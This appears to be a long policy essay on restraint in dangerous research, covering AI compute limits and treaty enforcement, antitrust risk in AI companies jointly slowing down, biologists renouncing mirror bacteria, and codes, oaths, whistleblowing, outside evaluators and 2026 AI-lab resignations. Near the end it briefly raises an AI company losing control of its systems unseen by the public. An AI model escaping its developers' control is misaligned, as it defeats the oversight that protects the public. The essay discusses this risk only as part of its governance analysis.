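- Laboratories would check the backgrounds of staff who do certain kinds of work, and monitor them.
- Amateurs would need a licence to alter organisms.
- Researchers would order DNA from a few closely monitored suppliers instead of buying machines to make their own.

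These measures cover thousands of scientists and their suppliers, and they work only while dangerous biology requires special skills or materials. If anyone could do such work at home, governments would have to choose between monitoring homes and relying on defences.

AI training could also become harder to detect as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation required. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 100 of the same chips in a little over four years, and 16 in about six, if it took equally long. Intelligence agencies might by then struggle to find it, and it would eventually be small enough to escape the draft treaty's inspections.

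| To stop | Inspectors would watch | Who would lose privacy |
|---|---|---|
| The largest AI training runs | Chip factories and big data centres | A few companies and their staff |
| Equally capable training on a few dozen chips | Small clusters and research into better methods | Thousands of researchers and many chip owners |
| Dangerous biology that needs a specialist laboratory | Laboratory staff and DNA orders | Biologists and their suppliers |
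| Dangerous biology that anyone could do | Homes | Potentially everyone |

The entries are rough judgements, but they show when Hodak would be right. A pause of a few years could be enforced mostly at large data centres. A permanent ban would have to cover ever smaller clusters as methods improved, or stop anyone from improving them, which is why the draft treaty restricts research as well as chips. To enforce the limits on research, governments would have to police what people study and publish.

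### Whether companies may agree to stop

Companies could try to avoid state coercion by agreeing among themselves to slow down, but this may violate American antitrust law, which bars rivals from agreeing to restrain competition. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those to fix prices or limit output. They judge others under the "rule of reason", by asking whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps.

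On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs, who want to represent subscribers across the country, allege that the companies struck an illegal deal, largely on the day the essay appeared, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with it. They also cite the July statement on pacing that senior employees had signed, and argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less.

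The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding together to slow down. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. To win, they would have to show that the public replies amounted to an agreement, and a chief executive who posts "Dario is right" has not obviously promised anything. But the executives would take a greater legal risk if they met privately and agreed on how much each company would slow down.

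Amodei had already written that the government need not take part in the companies' discussions, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies one. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached both Congress and regulators about a much broader exemption, which would cover a coordinated slowdown and not just conversations.

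Critics distrust the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. A joint slowdown could keep the leaders in front and save them money. Outsiders can't easily judge the companies' sincerity, because an honest plan to reduce the danger might begin with the same agreement as a cartel.

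In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object, or seek an advisory opinion from the Federal Trade Commission. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for rules that suppress competition. At least one was open to an exemption, and another preferred that the government regulate AI directly.

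Another panellist doubted that the authorities are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court decision. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. Companies that agreed to build AI more slowly because racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

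The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to. Sharing reports of dangerous behaviour in their models, or writing a common testing standard, should be fairly easy to defend. A shared limit on how fast anyone may improve a model is much harder to defend. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate joint work on security risks. Miller, a competition lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for such work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

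A law that limited every developer would make a private agreement unnecessary and leave the decision to people whom voters can remove. But President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Without such a law, the legally safest way for an American company to slow down is to do it alone, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next training run by six weeks.

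## How biologists turned against mirror bacteria

Several of the biologists best placed to build mirror bacteria gave up the idea within about five years, before any law forbade it or anyone had come close to succeeding. They then campaigned to keep anyone else from building them.

### Left- and right-handed molecules

Chemists call the left- or right-handedness of a molecule its chirality. Known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units, and nobody knows why. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, compares molecules that have to fit together to hands and gloves, since a left glove won't fit a right hand.

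In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Zhu (2025) gives the harmless example of mirror-image glucose, which tastes as sweet as ordinary glucose but supplies no calories because the body's enzymes cannot process it. Mirror molecules make promising drugs because enzymes break them down slowly and they provoke a much milder immune response. Chemists reported the first mirror protein in 1992, and dozens of mirror molecules are now candidates for treating cancer, infections and other diseases.

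Unlike a drug, a bacterium can multiply. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) worry that an animal's immune system might not respond properly to a mirror bacterium. Immune cells first have to detect an invader, then cut up its proteins and display the fragments, which helps to start the production of antibodies. All these steps depend on molecules fitting together. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut up and did not reliably trigger antibodies.

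Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy animal clears them. Mirror bacteria might multiply inside an animal that could not clear them and kill it, even if they had no special adaptation for causing disease. The same weakness could affect many species at once, including plants.

Mirror bacteria might also have few natural enemies outside the body. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many of the organisms that eat bacteria might not eat them. Mirror bacteria could then spread like an invasive species and keep infecting people, animals and crops. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

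### From exciting project to warning, 2019–2024

In February 2019, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met for four days in northern Virginia to find bold projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund. Ornes (2026) reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror bacteria were a leading choice. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," said John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, a pioneer of synthetic cells. The project might reveal how cells work or how life began, and the bacteria might produce mirror drugs. The group recommended funding a handful of research teams, and Adamala shared the initial grant. Public funders in China and Germany also supported mirror biology.

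As early as 1992, chemists at Purdue University had pointed out that escaped mirror organisms would be immune to attack by ordinary life. Biologists paid little attention because making such an organism seemed a remote prospect. Glass also blames the separation between disciplines, since chemists did not know how much progress biologists had made towards building cells, and biologists did not know how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become. The 2019 meeting included no immunologists or specialists in infectious disease.

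The doubts came from people who were looking for potential biological catastrophes. Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, had been compiling research on the worst biological risks since about 2016. In 2019 it began funding biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who had helped invent gene drives and then argued for limits on their use. The more Esvelt read about mirror bacteria, the more worried he became. In February 2022 he described the problem over dinner to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman could not, and neither could the ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists he consulted.

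Through late 2023 and early 2024, a growing group of scientists tried to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind when he considered the earlier steps of the immune response, because an immune system that fails to detect an invader may never make antibodies. Adamala was embarrassed not to have seen the risk herself. Glass began "feeling ill" as he realised that some 20 years of his own work might be preparing the way for a disaster.

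In December 2024, 38 scientists published their warning in *Science*, alongside a 299-page technical report. Most had started out sceptical about the risks, and some had made creating mirror bacteria a long-term goal. They argued that nobody should make mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They asked funders not to support such work and governments to consider laws against it.

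These changes of mind are better evidence than a warning from outsiders would have been, because Adamala and Glass were arguing against their own projects. But the 38 are not a fair sample of expert opinion. The group recruited some of its members by persuading them, and those who remained unpersuaded had no reason to sign.

### What funders and international bodies did next

In February 2025, fifty years after the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, scientists gathered there again for a conference called the Spirit of Asilomar. Nearly 100 people signed an appeal that nobody should create mirror life, according to Think Global Health. In the same publication, several scientists who had co-written the warning in *Science* argued that voluntary restraint was not enough. They knew of no research still aimed at creating mirror bacteria, but thought it would be hard to stop a determined person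 once the technology existed.

UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. At a workshop in Washington in September 2025, the lawyer Alta Charo pointed out that nobody could enforce it. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records her broader complaint that a moratorium with no criteria for ending it is a veiled prohibition. Under the *Science* warning, compelling evidence would end the halt, but the warning does not specify how much evidence would be compelling or who would judge it.

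Funders have more power than an ethics committee because they can withhold money. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have refused to pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, or have told synthetic biologists to avoid making it easier to create. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation is among those that refused. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The US government's policy of July 2026 barred federal money for creating mirror organisms. These rules don't cover privately funded laboratories or laboratories in countries whose governments have no such rules.

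In February 2026 the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* described few likely benefits from mirror organisms beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. In March the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* rated the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high". The board, which advises the Secretary-General, proposed a global forum to agree on red lines well before anyone could build such an organism.

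In July, RAND researchers Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) proposed *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. They would begin by seeking agreement with China and other scientific powers, because an agreement only among allies might start the competition it was meant to prevent. They also want the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is doing so. This promise is easier to make than it sounds, because a country's own mirror bacteria would not protect it from another country's, so it has nothing to gain by developing them first.

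The *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, an international group convened by the Carnegie Endowment think tank, is working out more detailed rules. Its four leaders include the president of the European Research Council and Chenli Liu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who also signed the 2024 warning.

Much of this activity depends on one organisation, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which some of the 38 authors helped to found. It asked the National Academies to hold the Washington workshop, and it provides the staff for the Carnegie group. Its money comes from Coefficient Giving, the Sloan Foundation and others. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a discussion in Geneva, bluntly asks who funds the science and who funds the alarm. Mainstream public agencies paid for the early research, while much of the money behind the warnings has come from donors concerned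 with existential risk. This funding is a reason to want independent reviews, but it doesn't affect whether an immune cell can detect a mirror protein. Sceptics also had ample opportunity to make their case at the Washington workshop.

### The case against alarm

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in Hangzhou is the most prominent critic of limits on this research. He has a great deal at stake, because his laboratory makes mirror molecules. He accepts that a ban on creating anything that endangers health or the environment "should be uncontroversial", but he objects to restricting today's research over an organism that he considers far beyond present-day science.

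Zhu supports this with his own experience. His group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest single chain reported when he wrote in 2025. The group had also been trying since 2016 to make a highly simplified mirror version of the ribosome, which assembles a cell's proteins, and was still years from succeeding. A bacterium needs hundreds to thousands of different components, many of them not yet characterised. Biologists cannot even assemble an ordinary self-replicating cell from parts taken from living cells.

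The scientists who issued the warning would dispute little of this. They thought mirror life was at least a decade away and would need major technical advances. According to the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), British experts convened by the government's chief scientific adviser in January 2025 leaned towards "at least decades", though they could not rule out a breakthrough that would speed things up.

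They disagree more about how to use the time. Zhu would use it to learn more before making rules. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, see it as a rare chance to keep a global threat from arising. Governments had no such chance with nuclear weapons, since they began negotiating limits only after the United States had used the bomb.

Zhu also compares a ban now to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. He writes that if such distant dangers justified moratoria, much of biotechnology, chemistry, physics and computer science would need them too. The comparison with alternating current leaves out the size of the harm, since engineers can fix a faulty electricity supply but nobody could recall a bacterium that had spread around the world.

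Other critics doubt that mirror bacteria would be so dangerous. Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, does not expect them soon and isn't sure they would be a threat. He told Ornes that they were "about position 382 on my list" of possible harms to humanity. At the Washington workshop he asked whether natural predators could attack them after all, and he still wanted more research because so much is unknown.

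Mirror bacteria might also have trouble surviving because many natural nutrients have the wrong handedness for them. Workshop participants added that biologists have learned how microbes live in the wild by studying species that succeeded, while the fossil record is full of organisms that failed. A new organism from a laboratory could easily fail too.

Adamala and colleagues reply that some nutrients have no handedness, and that many environments and the insides of animals contain enough of them for bacteria to grow. Mirror bacteria might also make up for having fewer usable nutrients by having no predators. Esvelt adds that even if the first version were too fragile to survive outside the laboratory, someone could make a hardier one.

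The mismatch might even make mirror bacteria less harmful to the animals they infect. The British experts noted that some ordinary bacteria cause disease by invading their host's cells, which mirror bacteria might be unable to do. Nobody knows whether this limitation would outweigh their advantage in avoiding the immune system. The experts also warned that mirror bacteria might harm their host just by taking up space, oxygen and nutrients, as a tumour does.

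Another objection concerns glycans, which are complex carbohydrates. Some natural glycans are left-handed and others right-handed, and the immune system can recognise both. Zhu therefore thinks a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than an isolated mirror protein. If he is right, the experiments with isolated proteins exaggerate the danger. But a stronger response might still be too weak to stop an infection, and wheat or bees might lack the defences that protect people. Adamala and colleagues argue that even a mirror bacterium able to infect fewer species could do unprecedented and irreversible harm.

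Esvelt says that no one has seriously challenged the claim that mirror life could wipe out everything. This is too strong, since the glycan argument is a reasonable challenge to part of that claim. So far, though, critics have given reasons to doubt a catastrophe, while the scientists who issued the warning ask for evidence that one would not happen.

Researchers could narrow the dispute without making a living cell, for example by testing how immune systems react to more kinds of mirror molecule. Both sides favour such research, though it would not settle how a complete organism would behave in soil or seawater.

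Zhu raises the possibility that mirror organisms already exist in nature. If they have always lived alongside ordinary life, they are presumably less dangerous than people fear. Nobody has found any, but the British experts said that existing methods of monitoring for disease would miss them. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) describes a newly proposed way to detect mirror life. A detector could also give warning of an escape, though doctors and farmers would have limited means of responding. A few existing antibiotics should work against mirror bacteria, but nobody could treat a whole ecosystem.

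### Where to draw the line

Since even Zhu opposes making dangerous organisms, the practical question is which earlier steps to forbid. The 2024 warning opposed new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules, but called for preventing anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes, or enough mirror proteins to build a cell.

Two of them, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, soon joined three other scholars in calling the warning incomplete. In *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, Evans, Devaraj and colleagues (2025) worry that some readers could take the warning to allow anything short of a living mirror cell, which would make the final step almost trivial. They also worry that others could take it to rule out any research that could someday help create one, which would include all of biochemistry.

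They want barriers where scientists stop while the public helps decide whether the next stage of research is worth the risk. A good barrier must be clear enough that everyone can tell who has crossed it, and it must mark a difference that people care about. Their model is the line between editing a patient's own cells and making changes that the patient's descendants would inherit. A rule that permits gene editing only for "serious" disease is a weak barrier, because people disagree about whether deafness, for example, is serious.

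| Proposed stopping point | Who suggests or discusses it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary ribosome made from scratch | Evans and colleagues | Stops useful research that has nothing to do with mirror life |
| The first ordinary self-replicating cell assembled from biological parts | Zhu | Allows all mirror-molecule work to continue until then |
| A limit on the length of mirror DNA | Government Office for Science | Could block the use of long mirror DNA for storing data |
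| A mirror ribosome | Evans and colleagues, among others | Gives up a faster way to make mirror drugs |
| A complete set of mirror genes or proteins | Adamala and colleagues | Leaves the mirror ribosome unsettled |
| Mirror machinery inside a membrane or cell wall | Evans and colleagues | Very close to a living cell |
| A mirror cell that cannot reproduce, or only in the laboratory | Evans and colleagues | Someone could remove the safeguard |

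The mirror ribosome is the most contested step. Adamala would stop there because she thinks getting from there to a self-replicating organism would be fairly straightforward. Ellington, though he has doubts about the danger, told the Washington workshop that it might be a red line. Evans and colleagues think it could serve as the forbidden step for now, since a viable mirror cell needs one and a scientist who had made one would certainly know it.

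Zhu replies that a mirror ribosome could greatly speed up drug discovery and would still be very far from a living organism. He is defending his own project, but stopping it would be a real loss to drug discovery. Of the stopping points in the table, this one creates the most direct conflict between caution and medicine.

Zhu would instead treat the first ordinary self-replicating cell as a checkpoint. Making a mirror version would be much harder, so he expects governments would still have time to write rules. Kalra and colleagues consider this kind of adaptive approach poor protection, because there may be few reliable warning signs and it might already be too late to contain the first successful experiment. Zhu's checkpoint also depends on governments acting quickly when someone reaches it, and the US government took more than ten months longer than planned to replace one of its policies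 on dangerous pathogens.

Whichever line governments choose, a ban has to define its target precisely. Charo recalled that some early bans on human cloning also covered ordinary laboratory work because legislators had defined cloning badly. A law against "mirror life" could also ban mirror drugs if it failed to distinguish molecules from organisms.

### Why restraint was cheap

By giving up mirror bacteria, the scientists lost a fascinating project and little else. As the British experts pointed out, chemists cannot yet make all the promising mirror molecules in large quantities without mirror bacteria, but better chemistry might solve that problem. Adamala and Glass could also keep building ordinary synthetic cells, which the warning explicitly encouraged. Because the scientists had so little to lose, the case fits Gardiner's conditions for giving priority to avoiding the worst outcome.

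No company was selling mirror bacteria or had built its business around them. Some companies do work on mirror molecules, and Ireland (2026) notes in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that someone who co-wrote the warning also co-founded a business making mirror proteins, but the warning did not apply to that business.

Armed forces had no obvious use for the bacteria either, because a weapon that infected people, animals and crops everywhere would also harm the country that released it. Kalra and colleagues warn that someone might wrongly believe they could control such a weapon. They also report that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell, so the agreement among scientists is broad but may not be complete.

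The biologists could also stop early, before anyone had devoted a career or a fortune to the last few steps toward a mirror cell. Stopping may become harder if mirror ribosomes start to produce valuable drugs. Evans and colleagues warn that once scientists or companies have invested in going further, it could be difficult to stop them from creating a mirror cell.

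## How restraint takes hold in a research community

The biologists who gave up mirror bacteria were few enough to persuade one another directly. Larger fields have tried to spread the same restraint through courses, codes of conduct and oaths, and by giving funders, journals and outsiders a say in the work. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, argues that people who worry about catastrophe overlook these methods because they think of governance as rules that a government imposes on scientists. In her view, scientists' training and their colleagues' expectations also shape a technology, often before any regulator gets involved.

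### Codes, oaths and courses

In July 2021 Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and a worldwide network of science academies published the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, ten principles for anyone writing a code of conduct for biologists. For example, scientists should consider at every stage of a project how others might misuse it, and institutions should train them to do so. Getting Chinese and American institutions to agree on a text was an achievement, but nobody can enforce the guidelines, and their effect on laboratory work is unknown.

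A code has more force when people can lose something by breaking it. Many community laboratories, where amateurs do biology outside universities and companies, admit only members who accept a shared code of ethics. Sundaram interviewed people who run and use these laboratories. She found that some also screen applicants and require members to work in pairs or groups, partly because a scandal at one laboratory could ruin the reputation of all of them. The people she interviewed had a reason to look responsible, and someone working alone has no membership to lose. Still, she found much more order than the field's "wild west" image suggests.

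Oaths are a more personal version of the same idea. Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British group, asks its members to sign a Science Oath for the Climate, promising to act at work and at home and to speak out in public. Sundaram thinks a joint pledge helps scientists who have private fears but don't want to voice them alone. Some laboratory evidence suggests that oaths work. In an experiment that Nicolas Jacquemet and colleagues published in 2019, people who had signed an oath to tell the truth lied less often when lying earned them money. An oath not to endanger humanity is harder to apply than an oath not to lie, because an AI engineer who has sworn it still has to work out whether a better training method would break it.

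Courses can reach scientists before they have a career to protect. *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (Rappert and Selgelid, 2013) mentions an online master's-level course on the misuse of biology, which Simon Whitby developed at the University of Bradford for people who will go on to teach the subject. Sundaram points out that relying on students is difficult because a doctoral student in the natural sciences usually works on whatever the supervisor has money for. She wants universities to back students who object, so that one unsympathetic supervisor cannot block the objection.

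### A test on software developers

At least one controlled study has examined whether a code of ethics changes what technical people decide. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society that has had one since 1972. The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience.

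Each participant imagined being the new lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the other half that the association's code was the backbone, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 dilemmas in random order and, for each one, chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

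The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers to any of the 11 dilemmas. One was based on the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that reduced a car's pollution only while regulators were testing it. The answers to that dilemma were:

| Group | Would build the software | Unsure | Would not build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, with the code | 5 | 1 | 23 |
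| Students, without it | 7 | 3 | 24 |
| Professionals, with the code | 21 | 1 | 27 |
| Professionals, without it | 21 | 3 | 32 |

Among the professionals, 43% of those who had seen the code would have built the cheating software, compared with 38% of those who had not. The groups were so small that, by a standard margin-of-error calculation, the code could have lowered the figure by as much as about 13 percentage points or raised it by as much as 24. So the study rules out a dramatic improvement but could easily have missed a modest one. Any benefit from the code was also harder to detect because the other group had just heard that their employer valued ethics. The professionals were answering a questionnaire, with no job or bonus at stake.

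The most interesting result was accidental. Afterwards, 19 students mentioned that they had recognised the Volkswagen story, and none of them would have built the software. Of the other 44 students, 12 would have. McNamara and colleagues suggest that reminding developers of real scandals may work better than giving them principles. They may be right, but students who follow the news may differ in other ways too, and only one professional mentioned the scandal. The finding is also a problem for preventive ethics, because nobody can recall a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, though Jonas hoped that imagining one would have the same effect.

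Evidence from other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies of simulated decisions in which people with a code of ethics made fewer unethical choices, and two that found no effect. They also cite a study of computer abuse at work, such as sabotage and writing viruses, which found that codes did little to prevent the abuse and that it mattered more whether employees denied responsibility for their actions. "Someone else will build it anyway" is a denial of this kind, so a course that showed what is wrong with the excuse might achieve more than a list of duties. In 2009, Alison Antes and colleagues combined 26 evaluations of ethics courses in the sciences and found modest benefits overall. But most such evaluations measure how students reason soon after a course, not how they act ten years later under pressure from an employer.

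### Funders and journals

Funders can require ethics training. Since 2010 the US National Science Foundation has required universities to teach responsible conduct to the students and junior researchers it pays, and many universities have met the requirement with online modules. Koepsell also wanted ethics training to be a condition of funding. Such a condition makes people attend, but it is harder to check whether they behave differently. Funders have more influence when they refuse to pay for particular experiments, as the American agencies now do for mirror organisms.

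Journals can refuse to publish. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave the methods out of the two papers on bird flu in ferrets. The editors waited while officials and flu researchers argued. The following March the board changed its mind, and both papers appeared with their methods later that year. Few journals were prepared for such a case. In a survey by David Resnik and colleagues at about that time, only 12 of the 155 biomedical journals that answered had a written policy on dual-use research. Even a journal with a policy can't prevent a dangerous virus from being made, because the virus already exists by the time an editor sees the paper.

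In 2020, the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, began requiring each paper to include a statement of its ethical aspects and likely effects on society. Sundaram calls this an important step. A year later, the organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist. Journals and conferences also have little control over the most advanced AI, because a company can train a model and sell access to it without publishing anything about how it works.

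### Whistleblowers and resident evaluators

Some Volkswagen engineers objected to the cheating software, but only to their managers. People who go to the authorities can lose their careers, and AI companies have sometimes added to the risk. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the demand after journalists reported it.

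A California law in force since January 2026 bars large AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger, and requires the companies to provide an anonymous way to do so. It mainly protects staff whose job is to manage safety risks, so an engineer who notices something alarming while training a model may not qualify. It is too early to judge the law's effect.

A warning can also be hard to tell from a leak. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had parted with three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Whatever happened in that case, a colleague who reads such a story may decide to keep quiet.

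Outside evaluators could make whistleblowing less necessary. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, roughly the same access as its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and request delays.

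These evaluators can discover a danger and tell the public about it, which is more than most outsiders could do before, but they cannot stop a training run. Both companies agreed to the arrangements voluntarily, and it is too early to know what either would do after a seriously damaging report.

### Rotblat's departure

When codes and procedures fail, a scientist can still leave the project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. In a 1985 essay he recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said at a dinner that March that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late in the year Rotblat learned that Germany had given up its own attempt to build a bomb. He asked to leave, and did so on Christmas Eve. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist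 to quit the project for reasons of conscience.

Rotblat's departure did not noticeably delay the bomb. It could not inspire others to follow him either, because security officers suspected him of spying and he had agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Rotblat wrote that the scientists who stayed were mostly curious to see whether the bomb would work, while some hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan and some feared for their careers.

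Rotblat achieved far more afterwards. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately to discuss disarmament. He and the organisation shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, and in his lecture he proposed a Hippocratic oath for scientists. Nobody can say how much Pugwash contributed to the arms treaties of the period, but he could hardly have done this work while working in a weapons laboratory.

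### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon was free to give his reasons for leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In early September 2026 he announced his departure on X and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

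Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not really understood the stakes. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, considers the reaction of Coxon's colleagues more unusual than his resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that the more senior employees are, the more worried they tend to be. Both men stayed at the company. Sundaram had noticed that established scientists often keep such fears to themselves, and Coxon's resignation seems to have made it easier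 for these two to speak.

Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier to join METR, and Coxon's posts prompted him to explain why sooner than he had planned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he doubts that politicians will find the will to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what it is doing. He argues that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing.

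It is harder to tell whether the resignations changed any company's conduct. Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace appeared within days of Coxon's posts, but he gave other reasons, including the Hugging Face break-in. In *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) attribute the surge of public attention that followed to Coxon and the chief executives together. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development.

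David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", that this method guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. Bostrom makes the same objection to learning from accidents. Robinson wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power stations, which use slow planning and layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot end in disaster. He did not think another rule would be enough, because, as he told NPR, "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

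OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. That same week, the company had cancelled the launch of a model that failed its safety tests. The cancellation is evidence that people inside the company can stop a launch. But OpenAI wrote the tests and judged the result, and it could decide differently next time.

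### Whether to stay or leave

Five days after Robinson's essay, Yoshua Bengio published an open letter to researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he admits that for years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He does not condemn people who stay, and accepts that they have information and resources outsiders lack. But he thinks safety teams are failing to slow the race, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

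The usual argument for staying in a job is that a less careful person would take it. Benton describes former colleagues who feel trapped between this worry and the risk of taking part in enormous harm. Replacement matters most when many careful people leave at once. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 researchers would refuse to work on a launch they thought unsafe. If half of those 40 resign, and only one in ten of their replacements would refuse, the number who would refuse falls from 40 to 22.

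But those 40 people protect the public only if they refuse when the time comes. In a passage that Bengio quotes, Coxon described to TIME an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accept the race and try to make their own small part of it safe. Someone who stays in order to have influence should be able to name a decision they have changed, or at least one that would make them leave. Otherwise they are helping to build the next model for the sake of influence that is only hypothetical.

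Refusing together gives employees much more power than resigning one at a time. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. But other companies took over the work, and Google withdrew its promise in 2025. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed, and he was back within days. This shows how much power employees have, but not that they would use it for safety, because they had a large financial interest in his return.

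Researchers who leave a company also deprive it of talent and legitimacy. A company known for caution attracts investors, customers and conscientious recruits, partly because of its best-known safety researchers. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, released on 18 November, says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of using "safety branding" to court these groups while quietly weakening its safety pledges. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the signed statement as a challenge to the company before it sold shares to the public.

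The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) notes that Anthropic has removed an important pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. Anyone who joined the company because of that pledge has good reason to reconsider working there.

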